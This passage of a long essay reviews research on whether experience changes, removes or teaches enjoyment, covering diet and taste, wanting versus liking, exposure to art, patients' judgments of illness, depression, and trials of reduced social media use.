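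People may also have enjoyed the fat-free pudding as much as before but rated it lower because they were now comparing it with richer foods. Neither account explains why the rich-yoghurt group also came to want the fattiest pudding less (p = 0.02). If their standard of richness had risen, they should have wanted it more. Perhaps they were tired of rich dairy food. To decide between loss and mere change, we would need to know whether they enjoyed other lean foods less, whether they enjoyed anything else more, and whether the old liking returned once they stopped eating the yoghurt.

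Brain scans showed that after the rich yoghurt, people responded more strongly to a signal that a milkshake was coming, and to the milkshake itself. Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues describe this as a rewiring of the brain's reward circuits that could encourage overeating. The stronger response does not show that the milkshake gave more pleasure, and they note that the dopamine system involved is not thought to affect how much people like food. They also cite a study in which rats that had long access to a high-fat diet kept avoiding ordinary chow after the rich food was gone. This is closer to the loss described in the argument from lost tastes, but avoiding chow shows only what the rats wanted.

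### Less salt, and more or less sugar

People who cut down on salt often say that their old food now tastes too salty. Mary Bertino, Gary Beauchamp and Karl Engelman confirmed this in *Long-term reduction in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt* (1982). They followed a small group of young adults on a low-sodium diet for five months. The dieters came to prefer less salt in soup and crackers, while a comparison group eating normally did not. In a later experiment (1986), the same researchers gave people extra salt. Those who sprinkled it on their food came to prefer saltier food, but those who swallowed it in tablets did not, so the change seems to come from tasting the salt rather than from its effect on the body.

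Tastes can change fairly quickly. In *The battle over "food addiction"*, Lustig (2025) cites research in which adults with high blood pressure learned to eat a lower-sodium diet over 8 to 12 weeks. He acknowledges his bias in the dispute over whether food can be addictive, but treats salt as a learned preference, not an addiction.

The saltiness people like best does not show how much they enjoy their food. The invented scores below describe one person before the diet and three possible outcomes after it.

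| | Half-salted soup | Fully salted soup |
|---|---|---|
| Before the diet | 5 | 8 |
| Afterwards, if the taste has merely changed | 8 | 5 |
| Afterwards, if the person has lost enjoyment | 5 | 3 |
| Afterwards, if the person has learned to enjoy more | 9 | 8 |

In all three cases the person used to prefer the fully salted soup and now prefers the half-salted one, so a researcher who reports only the favourite saltiness can't tell the cases apart. The everyday complaint about salty food suggests mere change, in which the old pleasure moves to a new level of salt. Most people would welcome that change because it is good for blood pressure, but this is a health benefit that soup ratings can't reveal.

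Health agencies have assumed that sweetness works in the same way, so that people who eat fewer sweet things will come to want them less. *The Sweet Tooth Trial*, published by Čad, Mars and colleagues in late 2025, tested this on 180 Dutch adults. For six months the researchers supplied about half of each person's food. Sweet-tasting items made up 7 per cent of this food for one group, 35 per cent for another and 80 per cent for a third. Participants believed the study was about how the colour, taste and texture of food affect eating habits. At intervals they rated how much they liked three familiar and three unfamiliar products, including chocolate custard and watermelon lemonade, each at five levels of sweetness. In a separate session they rated how sweet each one was.

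After six months the three groups did not differ in how their liking for sweetness had changed (p = 0.56), in how sweet things tasted to them (p = 0.99) or in how often they chose sweet food. Urine tests for sugar and sweeteners confirmed that the groups had eaten differently. When the supplies stopped, people drifted back to eating about as much sweet food as before.

Participants in Čad and colleagues' trial rated five levels of sweetness for both pleasure and intensity, and their ratings showed neither a shift in the favourite level nor a general fall in enjoyment. The trial does not rule out small effects, and it kept all three groups within the range of ordinary Dutch diets, so it has little bearing on someone who gives up sugar entirely. Nestle (2026), in *Industry-funded study of the week*, includes the trial in her running list of research that industry has paid for. The funding is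 a reason for caution, although the researchers registered their plan in advance and analysed the data without knowing who had eaten what.

A six-month change in diet did not alter the taste for sweetness, but a change of similar length did alter the taste for salt. Čad and colleagues describe the liking for sweetness as innate, which may be why it is harder to shift. None of these trials tested a pleasure that takes years to acquire. A taste for poetry might be more like the taste for salt, because people have to learn to enjoy poetry.

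### Wanting without liking

The rich yoghurt had a clearer effect on wanting than on liking. To show that the two can change separately, Kent Berridge, Terry Robinson and their colleagues measured liking by an animal's facial reactions instead of its choices. A rat with a drop of sugar solution in its mouth licks its lips and sticks out its tongue, while a bitter drop makes it gape. Human babies and apes make similar faces. The experimenter puts the liquid directly into the rat's mouth, so the rat does not have to want it or do anything to get it. The facial reactions showed that rats without dopamine, which never sought food, still liked sugar.

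Raising dopamine has the opposite effect. Susana Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mutant mice with unusually high levels of dopamine between their brain cells. The mice ran to a sweet reward faster than normal mice and got distracted less on the way, but their faces showed no more liking when they tasted it. Cindy Wyvell and Berridge (2000) injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into a reward area of rats' brains. When a signal associated with sugar came on, the rats pressed a lever for sugar much harder than usual, but they did not like it any more than before.

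Liking seems to depend on smaller areas of the brain than wanting does, and on different chemicals. Peciña and Berridge (2005) found a spot of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens where an opioid drug made rats show more liking for sugar. In much of the surrounding tissue, the same drug made them eat more without liking the food more.

In another salt experiment, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea would follow. The rats hated it and learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then made the rats deficient in sodium for the first time in their lives. The rats now wanted something they had never liked, and at the next test they rushed to the lever and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt while deficient.

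A value-learning system that watched only the lever presses would wrongly conclude that Wyvell and Berridge's rats had come to enjoy sugar more, because a rise in wanting and a rise in enjoyment produce the same behaviour. The experiments also suggest a possibility that the lapsed reader's record doesn't rule out. She might still be able to enjoy poetry and have lost only the desire to pick it up. In that case she would immediately enjoy hearing a poem read aloud, and would need no practice to recover her taste. This cannot explain Darwin's trouble with Shakespeare, because he tried reading Shakespeare and found it dull.

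How far this holds in people is less certain. Researchers cannot injure or inject healthy volunteers' brains as they do rats', and people can more easily fake their facial expressions. But some simple behavioural experiments show a similar gap. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who did not usually eat popcorn at the cinema ate less of the stale kind. People with a strong habit ate as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they said they disliked it, so the amount they ate did not show how much they enjoyed it. They ate less stale popcorn than fresh when they watched videos in a meeting room or had to eat with their non-dominant hand.

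In *Lusting While Loathing* (2010), Ab Litt, Uzma Khan and Baba Shiv produced a gap between wanting and enjoying by frustrating people. Participants who failed to win a prize were willing to pay more for it than those who had won it, but were also more willing to trade it away when they eventually got it. People might similarly keep wanting AI companions after they have stopped enjoying them.

Evidence about music complicates the view that dopamine drives wanting but plays no part in liking. Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) gave 27 healthy people a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that blocks it, and a placebo, in separate sessions. The first drug increased both the pleasure people took in music and the money they were willing to spend on it, and the second reduced both. Perhaps listening to music involves so much anticipation that wanting the next phrase is part of the pleasure. If so,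 the distinction between wanting and liking may be sharper for sugar than for music. The warning about choice holds either way, because the stale popcorn result does not depend on any theory of dopamine.

### Paintings seen again and again

Psychologists have studied a simpler way experience might change liking, the mere exposure effect, which Robert Zajonc made famous in 1968. People tend to like a thing more if they have encountered it before, even if they saw it too briefly to notice. The effect threatens Hume's standard of taste, since works that have pleased readers for two thousand years have also had that long to become familiar.

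James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, tested the effect with Impressionist paintings in a 2003 study. Students usually preferred pictures that appeared often in books to comparable ones that appeared rarely. Cutting then showed pictures for a couple of seconds at a time during a course on visual perception, without comment, and showed the obscure ones more often than the famous ones. By the end of the course, the students no longer preferred the famous ones. Cutting concluded that people admire the canon partly because they keep seeing it. On this reading, exposure changes taste without improving it, and a well-educated taste largely reflects what a person's teachers chose to show.

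But all of Cutting's paintings were fairly good. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Phelan and colleagues repeated his procedure with pictures they considered bad. Over seven weeks, students at the University of Leeds briefly saw paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American who sold vast numbers of glowing cottage scenes, and by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. The more often the students saw a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Press accounts disagree about whether they came to like the Millais paintings more, and the paper bases its conclusion on the decline in liking for the Kinkades.

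Meskin and colleagues think the students were noticing more of what was wrong with the pictures. If they are right, exposure is an easy way to learn, and what people like after long acquaintance is better evidence of quality than what they like at first sight, as Hume thought. The result is suggestive, but it has at least three other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is boredom. According to a theory described in *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, people enjoy getting to know a picture and then tire of it, and they tire sooner of simple pictures because there is less to learn. Kinkade's paintings may be simple as well as bad, so the students may have tired of them sooner. Or the students may have found the pictures unpleasant from the start, and repetition may have made this worse. Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran (2019) reported such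 an effect in *Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli*, using images shown too briefly for people to notice, though only in a conference poster. Meskin and colleagues reply that the paintings they used were not negative in the sense psychologists usually mean. And because Kinkade was the only bad painter in the study, the students may have come to like Kinkade's work less, rather than bad painting in general.

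The researchers also built their conclusion into their choice of pictures. In a blog post about the experiment, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) openly explain that they had considered using some other bad paintings, but came to like them and found some of them smart or funny. They dropped these paintings because they should have come to like truly bad ones less. If a painting stops counting as bad once people come to like it, no experiment could find that exposure makes people like bad paintings more. Mill risked the same mistake when he disqualified judges who preferred the lower pleasure. An independent panel could have chosen the pictures before anyone had seen them twice. In *Bad Art*, Meskin says more cautiously that exposure to bad art "may decrease" liking for it.

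Nanay, in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, raises two objections that apply to both experiments. The first is that Cutting's students mostly gave their verdicts in less than a second, whereas the philosopher Richard Wollheim spent an average of two hours in front of a painting before he judged it. Snap reactions probably have some bearing on considered judgements, but they are a poor substitute for them. The second is that both experiments tested whether people came to like the particular pictures they had seen, not whether seeing many Impressionist paintings makes someone enjoy one that is new to them. This objection matters more for lost tastes, because Darwin stopped enjoying poetry in general.

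Later experiments cast doubt on whether repetition has much effect. Smith (2025), in *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, found that seeing abstract paintings repeatedly did not make people like them more, and that three repetitions made people feel less moved by them. Paintings that happened to bring back a memory from the viewer's own life were more moving. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, showed 40 people the same 40 photographs of buildings twice. People called about as many of them beautiful the second time as the first, although their brains responded differently to the more recognisable photographs. Two viewings in one session are too few to show much about taste. These results suggest that how much people enjoy a picture depends on more than how often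 they have seen it, but they do not show that quality makes the difference.

### Learning to like difficult pictures

People seem to gain enjoyment when they think about what they are looking at. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, Belke, Leder and Carbon (2015) used two sorts of portrait, one easy to take in and one puzzling. Inexperienced viewers who evaluated the portraits repeatedly came to like the puzzling ones more. Viewers who only looked at the portraits, or only judged how familiar they were, showed no such increase. The researchers found the same effect with a new and wider set of portraits.

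This pattern favours learning over mere change. If familiarity alone had raised the ratings, they should have risen in all the tasks. Belke and colleagues believe that viewers enjoyed working out what the difficult portraits meant. But their study had no independent check, like the key in the wine cask, that the viewers had understood something that was there. People may also persuade themselves that a puzzling picture was worth the effort they spent on it, which would raise their ratings whether the picture was profound or empty.

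*Cognitive and affective reflection increases appreciation for less preferred subcategories* comes closer to testing a capacity. Its experimenters encouraged people to reflect on examples of a kind of art that was not their favourite. Afterwards people liked that kind of art more, were keener to see other examples and spent longer looking at them. One of the studies found no evidence that mere exposure was responsible. The result answers Nanay's objection because the gain carried over to new works.

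The participants liked their favourite kind of art as much as before, so they had gained a pleasure without losing one. This is the clearest sign of learning in any of these experiments, and it brings them closer to being experienced judges. But the training was short, and someone who spends twenty years on a new art has less time to keep up the old one.

Exposure to one kind of thing can also increase enjoyment of another, without any lesson in appreciation. In *Taste in Art*, Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring (2017) asked people to rate abstract paintings before and after a lecture. Those whose lecture included microscope images of stained body tissue rated certain abstract paintings higher afterwards. A lecture on art history raised the ratings of all the paintings, and a lecture on the history of a town, with no pictures, raised none. The tissue images may have trained people to see order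 in blotches of colour, which would be a kind of learning, or they may only have made the blotches familiar. Higher ratings alone cannot show which. It would help to know whether these viewers could now tell a careful abstract painting from a random one.

### What experts stop feeling

In *Emotionally Numb* (2021), Matthew Rocklage, Derek Rucker and Loran Nordgren found that people's responses became less emotional as they gained experience in a field. This suggests that learning does not always add pleasure. The researchers analysed about six million observations from more than 700,000 people, many of them online reviews of films, wine and beer, and used the reviewers' choice of words to measure how strongly they felt. They found the same pattern when they compared experts with novices and when they followed the same people over time.

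A change in vocabulary need not reflect a change in feeling. Someone who has read a lot of wine criticism may write about tannins instead of how much they love a wine, but enjoy it just as much. So Rocklage and colleagues also ran experiments in which they gave novices a framework for analysing what they were looking at, like the ones experts develop over years. The novices then felt less. When the researchers steered experts away from using their framework, the experts' feelings came back.

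The recovery is the most informative result, because a change of instructions could hardly have restored the experts' capacity for feeling if years of practice had destroyed it. It seems that they still had the capacity and that their habit of analysis was interfering with it, much as Aristotle's flute lover could not follow an argument while someone was playing. This is learning with a drawback, rather than the loss Darwin described or mere change. An expert can apparently avoid the drawback for an evening by watching a film without taking notes.

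This may partly explain why the trained listener scored pop songs at 2. Before concluding that she had lost the capacity to enjoy them, a tester could ask her to stop listening for faults and dance. If her pleasure returned, she could still serve as a judge of both kinds of music. The experiment can't settle whether her life goes better with a more discerning ear or with stronger feelings, because it measures emotion and not the value of seeing a film clearly.

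Reviews are also poor evidence about lost tastes. People who keep reviewing wine for years still care about it. Those who lose interest altogether stop posting, and researchers cannot use the data to distinguish them from people who have merely become busy.

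## Patients and others who report from both sides of a change

Many people lose their health, sometimes for years, and then regain it, which no experimenter could arrange. They come closer than anyone else to Mill's experienced judges because they have lived in both states. Unlike people who take up string quartets, they did not choose the change, so their judgment is less likely to reflect what they already liked.

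People who have experienced both states can still be wrong about how they compare. They are in only one of the states when they answer, and have to remember the other. Someone who has just recovered may be expressing relief, which will fade, rather than the lasting value of being well. People may also use a rating scale differently after an illness, so that they now rate as good a day they once called tolerable.

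### Remembering a colostomy

In a colostomy, a surgeon brings part of the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, so that waste collects in a bag outside the body. Surgeons can later reverse some colostomies. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 patients, 100 of whom had regained normal bowel function after a reversal, and 567 people from the wider community. They used the time trade-off method, in which people say how much of their remaining life they would give up to spend the rest in good health. Someone who would give up two years out of ten values life with the condition at 0.8, on a scale where good health is 1.

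Former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about as low as the community sample did. Both groups of patients had lived with and without a colostomy, so knowing both states did not make them agree. Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients did not really remember what it had been like, and relied instead on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them.

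Another study makes me less sure that memory was to blame. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 patients after surgery, 30 with a permanent opening and 41 with one that surgeons might reverse. Over six months, average life satisfaction in the permanent group rose from 4.06 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale. In the other group it fell from 4.44 to 3.95, a change small enough to be due to chance. The researchers think hoping for a reversal kept people from getting used to their situation. Only 33 patients gave usable answers at both the start and the end, so the result needs repeating. But if it is right, the former patients in the earlier survey, whose colostomies had all been reversible, may have had a worse time than the current patients and remembered it correctly.

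To test memory, researchers need to question the same people during an illness and after it. *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life* reports that women remembered their earlier state as worse than they had recorded it on seven of ten scales. They had rated their ability to carry on with work and leisure at an average of 72 out of 100, but remembered it as 41. Yet they remembered their overall quality of life fairly accurately (53 recorded, 56 remembered). According to *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms*, hernia and gall bladder patients also exaggerated their earlier symptoms, and therefore how much surgery had helped. But *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures* found only small differences between what hip and knee patients remembered and what they had reported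 before surgery.

When people misremember an illness, they seem to remember it as worse than it was. If Darwin had recovered his love of poetry, he might similarly have exaggerated how dreary his life had been without it.

### A week of moods on dialysis

In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues recorded people's moods as they occurred, rather than relying on memory. They studied 49 people with kidney failure, who needed a machine to filter their blood three times a week, and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. Everyone carried a handheld computer for a week. It beeped at random moments, usually once in every 90 minutes of the day, and they rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The researchers also asked them to recall the week and to imagine other states of health.

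| Average mood | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled afterwards | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined, on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined, never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The gap between the recorded moods could be due to chance (p = 0.16), though the study could easily have missed a real difference of about a tenth of a point. Healthy people expected to be miserable on dialysis, and they badly misjudged how patients felt. Only 35 per cent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so the study might have left out the unhappiest. But many of those who refused filled in a short questionnaire, and their average mood was 0.74.

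Kidney patients expected that their mood would average 1.16 if they were healthy, but healthy people averaged only 0.83. Riis and colleagues conclude from this that patients don't realise how well they have adapted. That is probably right, but the study compares the patients with different people who were healthy. Nobody had recorded the patients' moods before their kidneys failed, and they may already have been unusually cheerful.

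### Whether the scale has moved

Riis and colleagues acknowledge that the beeping computers do not solve the problem of changed standards. A patient's "very pleasant" might be a healthy person's "slightly pleasant". *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a test for this. Researchers asked people with and without diabetes or emphysema to rate 26 other circumstances, among them dandruff, a long commute, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia, before rating the illness. If illness had made patients more generous with high numbers, they should have rated the other circumstances higher than healthy people did, but they did not. Patients also ranked their own illness as less bad, relative to the rest of the list, than healthy people ranked it, and a general shift in the scale cannot explain a difference in ranking.

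Patients might also claim to be happier than they are. In another study that Loewenstein and Ubel report, researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease to ask how satisfied they were with their lives. They told half that the call came from their clinic, and half that it came from a university surveying local people. The two groups gave equally high ratings.

People do sometimes interpret the same scale differently. Loewenstein and Ubel mention that older people mean something different by "perfect health" than younger people do, which hides some of their decline. Time trade-offs are less prone to this problem, since a month is the same length for everyone. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* used them to compare about 200 people who had this bowel disease with 221 members of the public. Patients gave a severe form of the disease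 a value of 0.73, compared with 0.65 from the public, but the groups agreed closely about a mild form (0.87 and 0.88). So patients and outsiders still disagree when a different method is used, at least about severe illness.

### Whose valuation should count

Health services need to settle this, because they use such figures to decide which treatments to pay for. Britain, like most countries, asks the public. Kahneman (2008) argued in a lecture that when sighted people say how bad blindness would be, they are expressing fear. They are probably thinking of the shock of losing their sight, which is a small part of a life without it.

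The case for using patients' figures is strongest if patients have learned something. A person who has managed a colostomy bag for years knows how much trouble it is, while outsiders can only guess. If patients have adapted, so that their moods have really recovered, they are reliable about how the condition feels but may leave out what they can no longer do. If they have merely lowered their standards, their ratings overstate how they feel. The public's lower figure might then be closer to the truth, though only by luck, since it came from fear. *It must be awful for them* raises the further possibility that neither group is mistaken and each is judging the condition from its own starting point.

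Patients seem to think that mood is not all that matters. Loewenstein and Ubel report that colostomy patients whose moods were much like other people's would typically give up 18 months of a remaining ten years to have normal bowels. In an older study, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys. These patients might be making the same mistake as in the guess of 1.16, by expecting health to make them happier than it would. But an experiment on people imagining disabilities suggests that this is not the whole explanation. People rated life with paraplegia or an amputated leg more highly after thinking about how they had got over past events, but a similar exercise did not change how much life people would give up to avoid a disability.

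Loewenstein and Ubel infer that people care about what they can do, even when being unable to do it does not make them unhappy. They conclude that neither happiness nor choice alone can measure welfare. Their evidence supports one part of the argument from lost tastes by showing that people can want a capacity back even when their moods are normal without it. However, these patients know what they have lost, so they resemble the real Darwin more than the forgetful one.

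### When outsiders are the ones who are wrong

Barnes's objection to explaining contentment as adaptation is weak for kidney failure, which is plainly bad. It is much stronger for deafness or blindness from birth, because the person never had hearing or sight and so has not lowered their hopes after losing it.

Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for *The Disability Paradox* (1999). Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent described their quality of life as good or excellent. This is a paradox only to someone who expected them to be unhappy. Such expectations can be wrong about the direction of an effect as well as its size. In the dialysis study, healthy people predicted bad moods where patients recorded good ones.

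There is also evidence that becoming disabled often does lasting harm. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), Richard Lucas used yearly German and British surveys of the same people before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction dropped and recovered very little. *Patient-Reported Trajectories After Intestinal Stoma Formation* likewise cites recent reviews that link bowel openings to a poorer quality of life in people with colorectal cancer. Lucas's method measures change better because it compares people with their earlier selves. But it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the disability and how much from lost income, pain, inaccessible buildings, or employers who made no allowance for it. It also provides no evidence about people who have always been disabled.

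### Losing pleasure and getting it back

Anhedonia, one of the two main symptoms of depression, is the loss of pleasure or interest in things a person used to enjoy. It is the clearest case of a lost capacity for enjoyment, clearer even than the fading of Darwin's tastes, because food, music, company and work can all stop giving pleasure within weeks. The pleasure also often returns when the depression lifts.

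Researchers have studied whether depressed people enjoy things less or only expect to. Helen Wu and colleagues (2017) prompted 41 depressed and 39 healthy adults eight times a day for a week, asking about the activities they were looking forward to and how these turned out. Depressed people expected and experienced less pleasure, but they predicted it about as accurately as healthy people did. A depressed woman who expects little pleasure from a concert tonight may therefore be right, but we can learn almost nothing from her prediction about how much she would enjoy the concert if she were well.

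Other results suggest that depressed people still enjoy some things. Gabriel Dichter and colleagues (2010) found that depressed people liked sugar solutions about as much as anyone else, while Michael Treadway and colleagues (2012) found them less willing than others to work for larger rewards. This looks like the gap between wanting and liking in Berridge's rats. Lauren Bylsma and colleagues (2011) found that depressed people rated daily events as less pleasant than healthy people did, but that good events relieved their low mood more.

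In one treatment, behavioural activation, patients plan and carry out activities before they feel like doing them. In a trial with 440 adults, David Richards and colleagues (2016) found that it worked about as well as cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard treatment. The trial measured depression in general, not pleasure in particular activities, but it is some evidence that people can help to restore lost wants by acting against their present ones, as the lapsed reader would have to do.

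Recovered patients tend to describe their earlier indifference as part of the illness. In *Darkness Visible* (1990), the novelist William Styron wrote that he had been numb to music, and to all pleasure, for months when a passage of Brahms in a film moved him sharply, and he thought of all the joys his house had known. Mill, looking back on his own crisis, also treated his indifference as a condition he had been in, not as a discovery about books or music. Both were gifted writers with a story of recovery to tell, and nobody seems to have asked a large sample of former patients whether the things they ignored had been worth wanting all along. Mark Zimmerman and colleagues (2006) asked 535 outpatients in treatment for depression what would count as recovery. The answers they most often called very important included optimism, self-confidence and feeling like their usual selves again.

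Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues (2008) saw interest return much faster. They implanted electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, one of the brain's reward areas, in three people whose depression had not responded to other treatments. Within about a minute of the current coming on, one woman said she wanted to take up bowling again, which she had enjoyed before she fell ill. She had apparently learned nothing new about bowling in that time. Three patients are too few to prove much, though, and wanting to bowl doesn't mean she would enjoy it.

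Depressed people usually know that something is wrong, so anhedonia is not the best example of an unnoticed loss. Loewenstein and Ubel quote a fictional example from Stefan Zweig's story *Fantastic Night*, whose narrator has recently begun to feel things deeply. He recalls that he was not unhappy before, since almost all his wishes came true, but he now finds it nearly impossible to judge how happy he was. If real people resemble him, even someone who has recovered from an unnoticed loss may be a poor judge of what it was like.

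### Foreseeing one's own change

People could guard against losing a taste if they saw the loss coming. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue in *The End of History Illusion* that people rarely see it coming, because at every age they think they have more or less finished changing. The studies involved more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme. In the study of preferences, 7,130 people named their favourite music, food, hobby and kind of holiday, and their best friend. Some said whether each had been different ten years earlier, and others said whether each would be different in ten years. People of a given age expected fewer changes than people ten years older remembered.

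A smaller experiment measured the mistake in dollars. Participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, calls the comparison unfair because someone thinking of an old favourite may have heard its disappointing later albums or already seen it several times, and nobody can know such things about the next ten years.

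Jarrett also objects that the researchers never followed anyone to see how much they changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this by comparing their personality results with a long-running American survey. People in the survey had changed about as much as the researchers' own participants remembered changing, and more than those participants predicted they would change. But the two studies used different questionnaires, and the researchers made no such check for preferences.

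A more basic problem is that a perfect forecaster could appear to have the illusion. If each of your five favourites has a 30 per cent chance of changing, the best guess about each is that it will stay the same, so you would predict no changes when on average one and a half would occur. The researchers' supplement contains a hint that this matters. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers reduced to same or different. On the full scale, where people could express doubt, the effect remained but fell from 0.19 to 0.06 in standardised units.

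Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used three waves of the same American survey to compare the changes in life satisfaction that 2,390 adults predicted with what happened about nine years later. About 36 per cent had expected too little change, 38 per cent were accurate and 26 per cent had expected too much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and found that, when they counted rises and falls alike, people had underestimated the average size of the change. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, got the same result by this measure (0.97 points of actual change against 0.82 predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10). But they point out that direction matters, because younger and middle-aged people had expected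 too much improvement and the oldest too much decline.

Whether people foresee decline is the most important question for lost tastes. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, asked 155 students to rate their personalities on 100-point scales and to predict their ratings a year later. Those whose ratings fell (by 12 points on average) had expected a rise of nearly 4, and those whose ratings rose (by 13 on average) had expected a rise of nearly 8. This is weaker evidence that people fail to foresee decline than it seems, because if everyone expects a small improvement and half then get worse, that half will always have made the larger error. Some of the falls were probably also noise, since people seldom give exactly the same rating twice.

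People who expect to improve are still poorly prepared to lose something. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* found similar optimism in people with spinal cord injuries. They expected their self-rated health to rise by 0.16, but it rose by only 0.06. None of these studies asked people which pleasures they expected to lose and later checked whether they had lost them.

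## Trials of social media and AI systems that respond to what users want

People open an app because they want to, and the company that runs it uses what they open, watch and rate to decide what to offer next. If using the app changes what people want, the company is learning from preferences that its own product helped to form. Researchers have tested for such changes by randomly assigning people to stop using an app, use it less or start using it.

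### A month without Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised. They also reported higher well-being. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief that reviews this and later trials, gives the gain as 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

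Once they were free to return, the people who had left Facebook used it much less than the others did. They would also accept a smaller payment to give it up again. Economists usually measure what a free service is worth to people by the payment they would demand to give it up, and Allcott and colleagues conclude that such figures may be too high.

The lower valuation has several possible explanations. People may have learned that they could manage without Facebook, or a habit may have weakened, as in Becker and Murphy's model. They may also have lost some of their ability to enjoy it. A lover of poetry who gave up reading for a month might ask for less money to give it up again because her skill had slipped, and we would call that a loss. This last explanation is unlikely for Facebook because people felt slightly better in the weeks without it, which we would hardly expect if they had been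 losing the ability to enjoy something good.

### Using a phone more than one would choose

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to separate habit from lack of self-control. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long each spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. The group still used these apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and for 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, so cutting down had evidently made it easier to keep use low.

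The participants predicted this lasting effect accurately. Yet when they learned about the payments three weeks ahead, they hardly cut down in preparation. Their response was about 12 per cent of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take full account of their habits. So people can know how a habit works and still choose as if they did not. The lapsed reader might likewise know that her skill would return with practice and still choose the light entertainment.

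In another part of the trial, people could set daily limits on each app, which took effect the following day. Nobody paid them to do this, but 89 per cent set limits, and 78 per cent still had limits that restricted them in the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People who would give up money to restrict themselves evidently do not think their choices in the moment are the best guide to what they want.

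Less use today also weakens the habit tomorrow, so the full effect of poor self-control is larger than 22 minutes. Allcott and colleagues estimate it at 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use. This estimate depends on their model, including how quickly they assume a habit fades. The effect also varied widely between people. It was under ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

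People can overuse something and still benefit from it. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that poor self-control costs $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users. Those estimates rest largely on how much money people would demand to give up the platform. That amount fell after people spent a month off Facebook, so the benefit may be smaller than estimated.

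The 31 per cent estimate uses what people wanted in advance as the standard. It would cover the real Darwin, who wished he spent his evenings differently. But about 42 per cent of the participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. Many of them may have had good reason to be satisfied, but others may no longer have missed what the phone had replaced, and those people would not set a limit.

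Another result bears more directly on capacities. The people the researchers paid to cut down reported slightly higher well-being, again by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better and were less distracted. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not clearly change. Enjoying a long poem takes concentration, so heavy phone use could make *Paradise Lost* tedious to someone even if their ear for verse was as good as ever. The trial is only weak evidence of this, because participants rated their own concentration, may have expected it to improve, and were not asked to read anything before and after.

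Newer trials have mostly confirmed that the average effects on well-being are small. According to the 2026 brief, a further five weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a similar index by about 0.05 standard deviations. The brief also describes a finding by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) that people may use a platform even though they would prefer it not to exist. They stay because everyone else is there and leaving would cut them off. Their choice to stay is therefore a poor guide to whether the platform is good for them, even though their tastes have not changed.

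The brief suggests distinguishing an addictive feature, such as a feed that never ends, from a merely entertaining one by asking whether people would keep the feature if they were choosing in advance. This is a good test for temptation but a weaker one for lost tastes. A feature that slowly dulled people's enjoyment of anything longer than a minute would pass once they no longer wanted anything longer.

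### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

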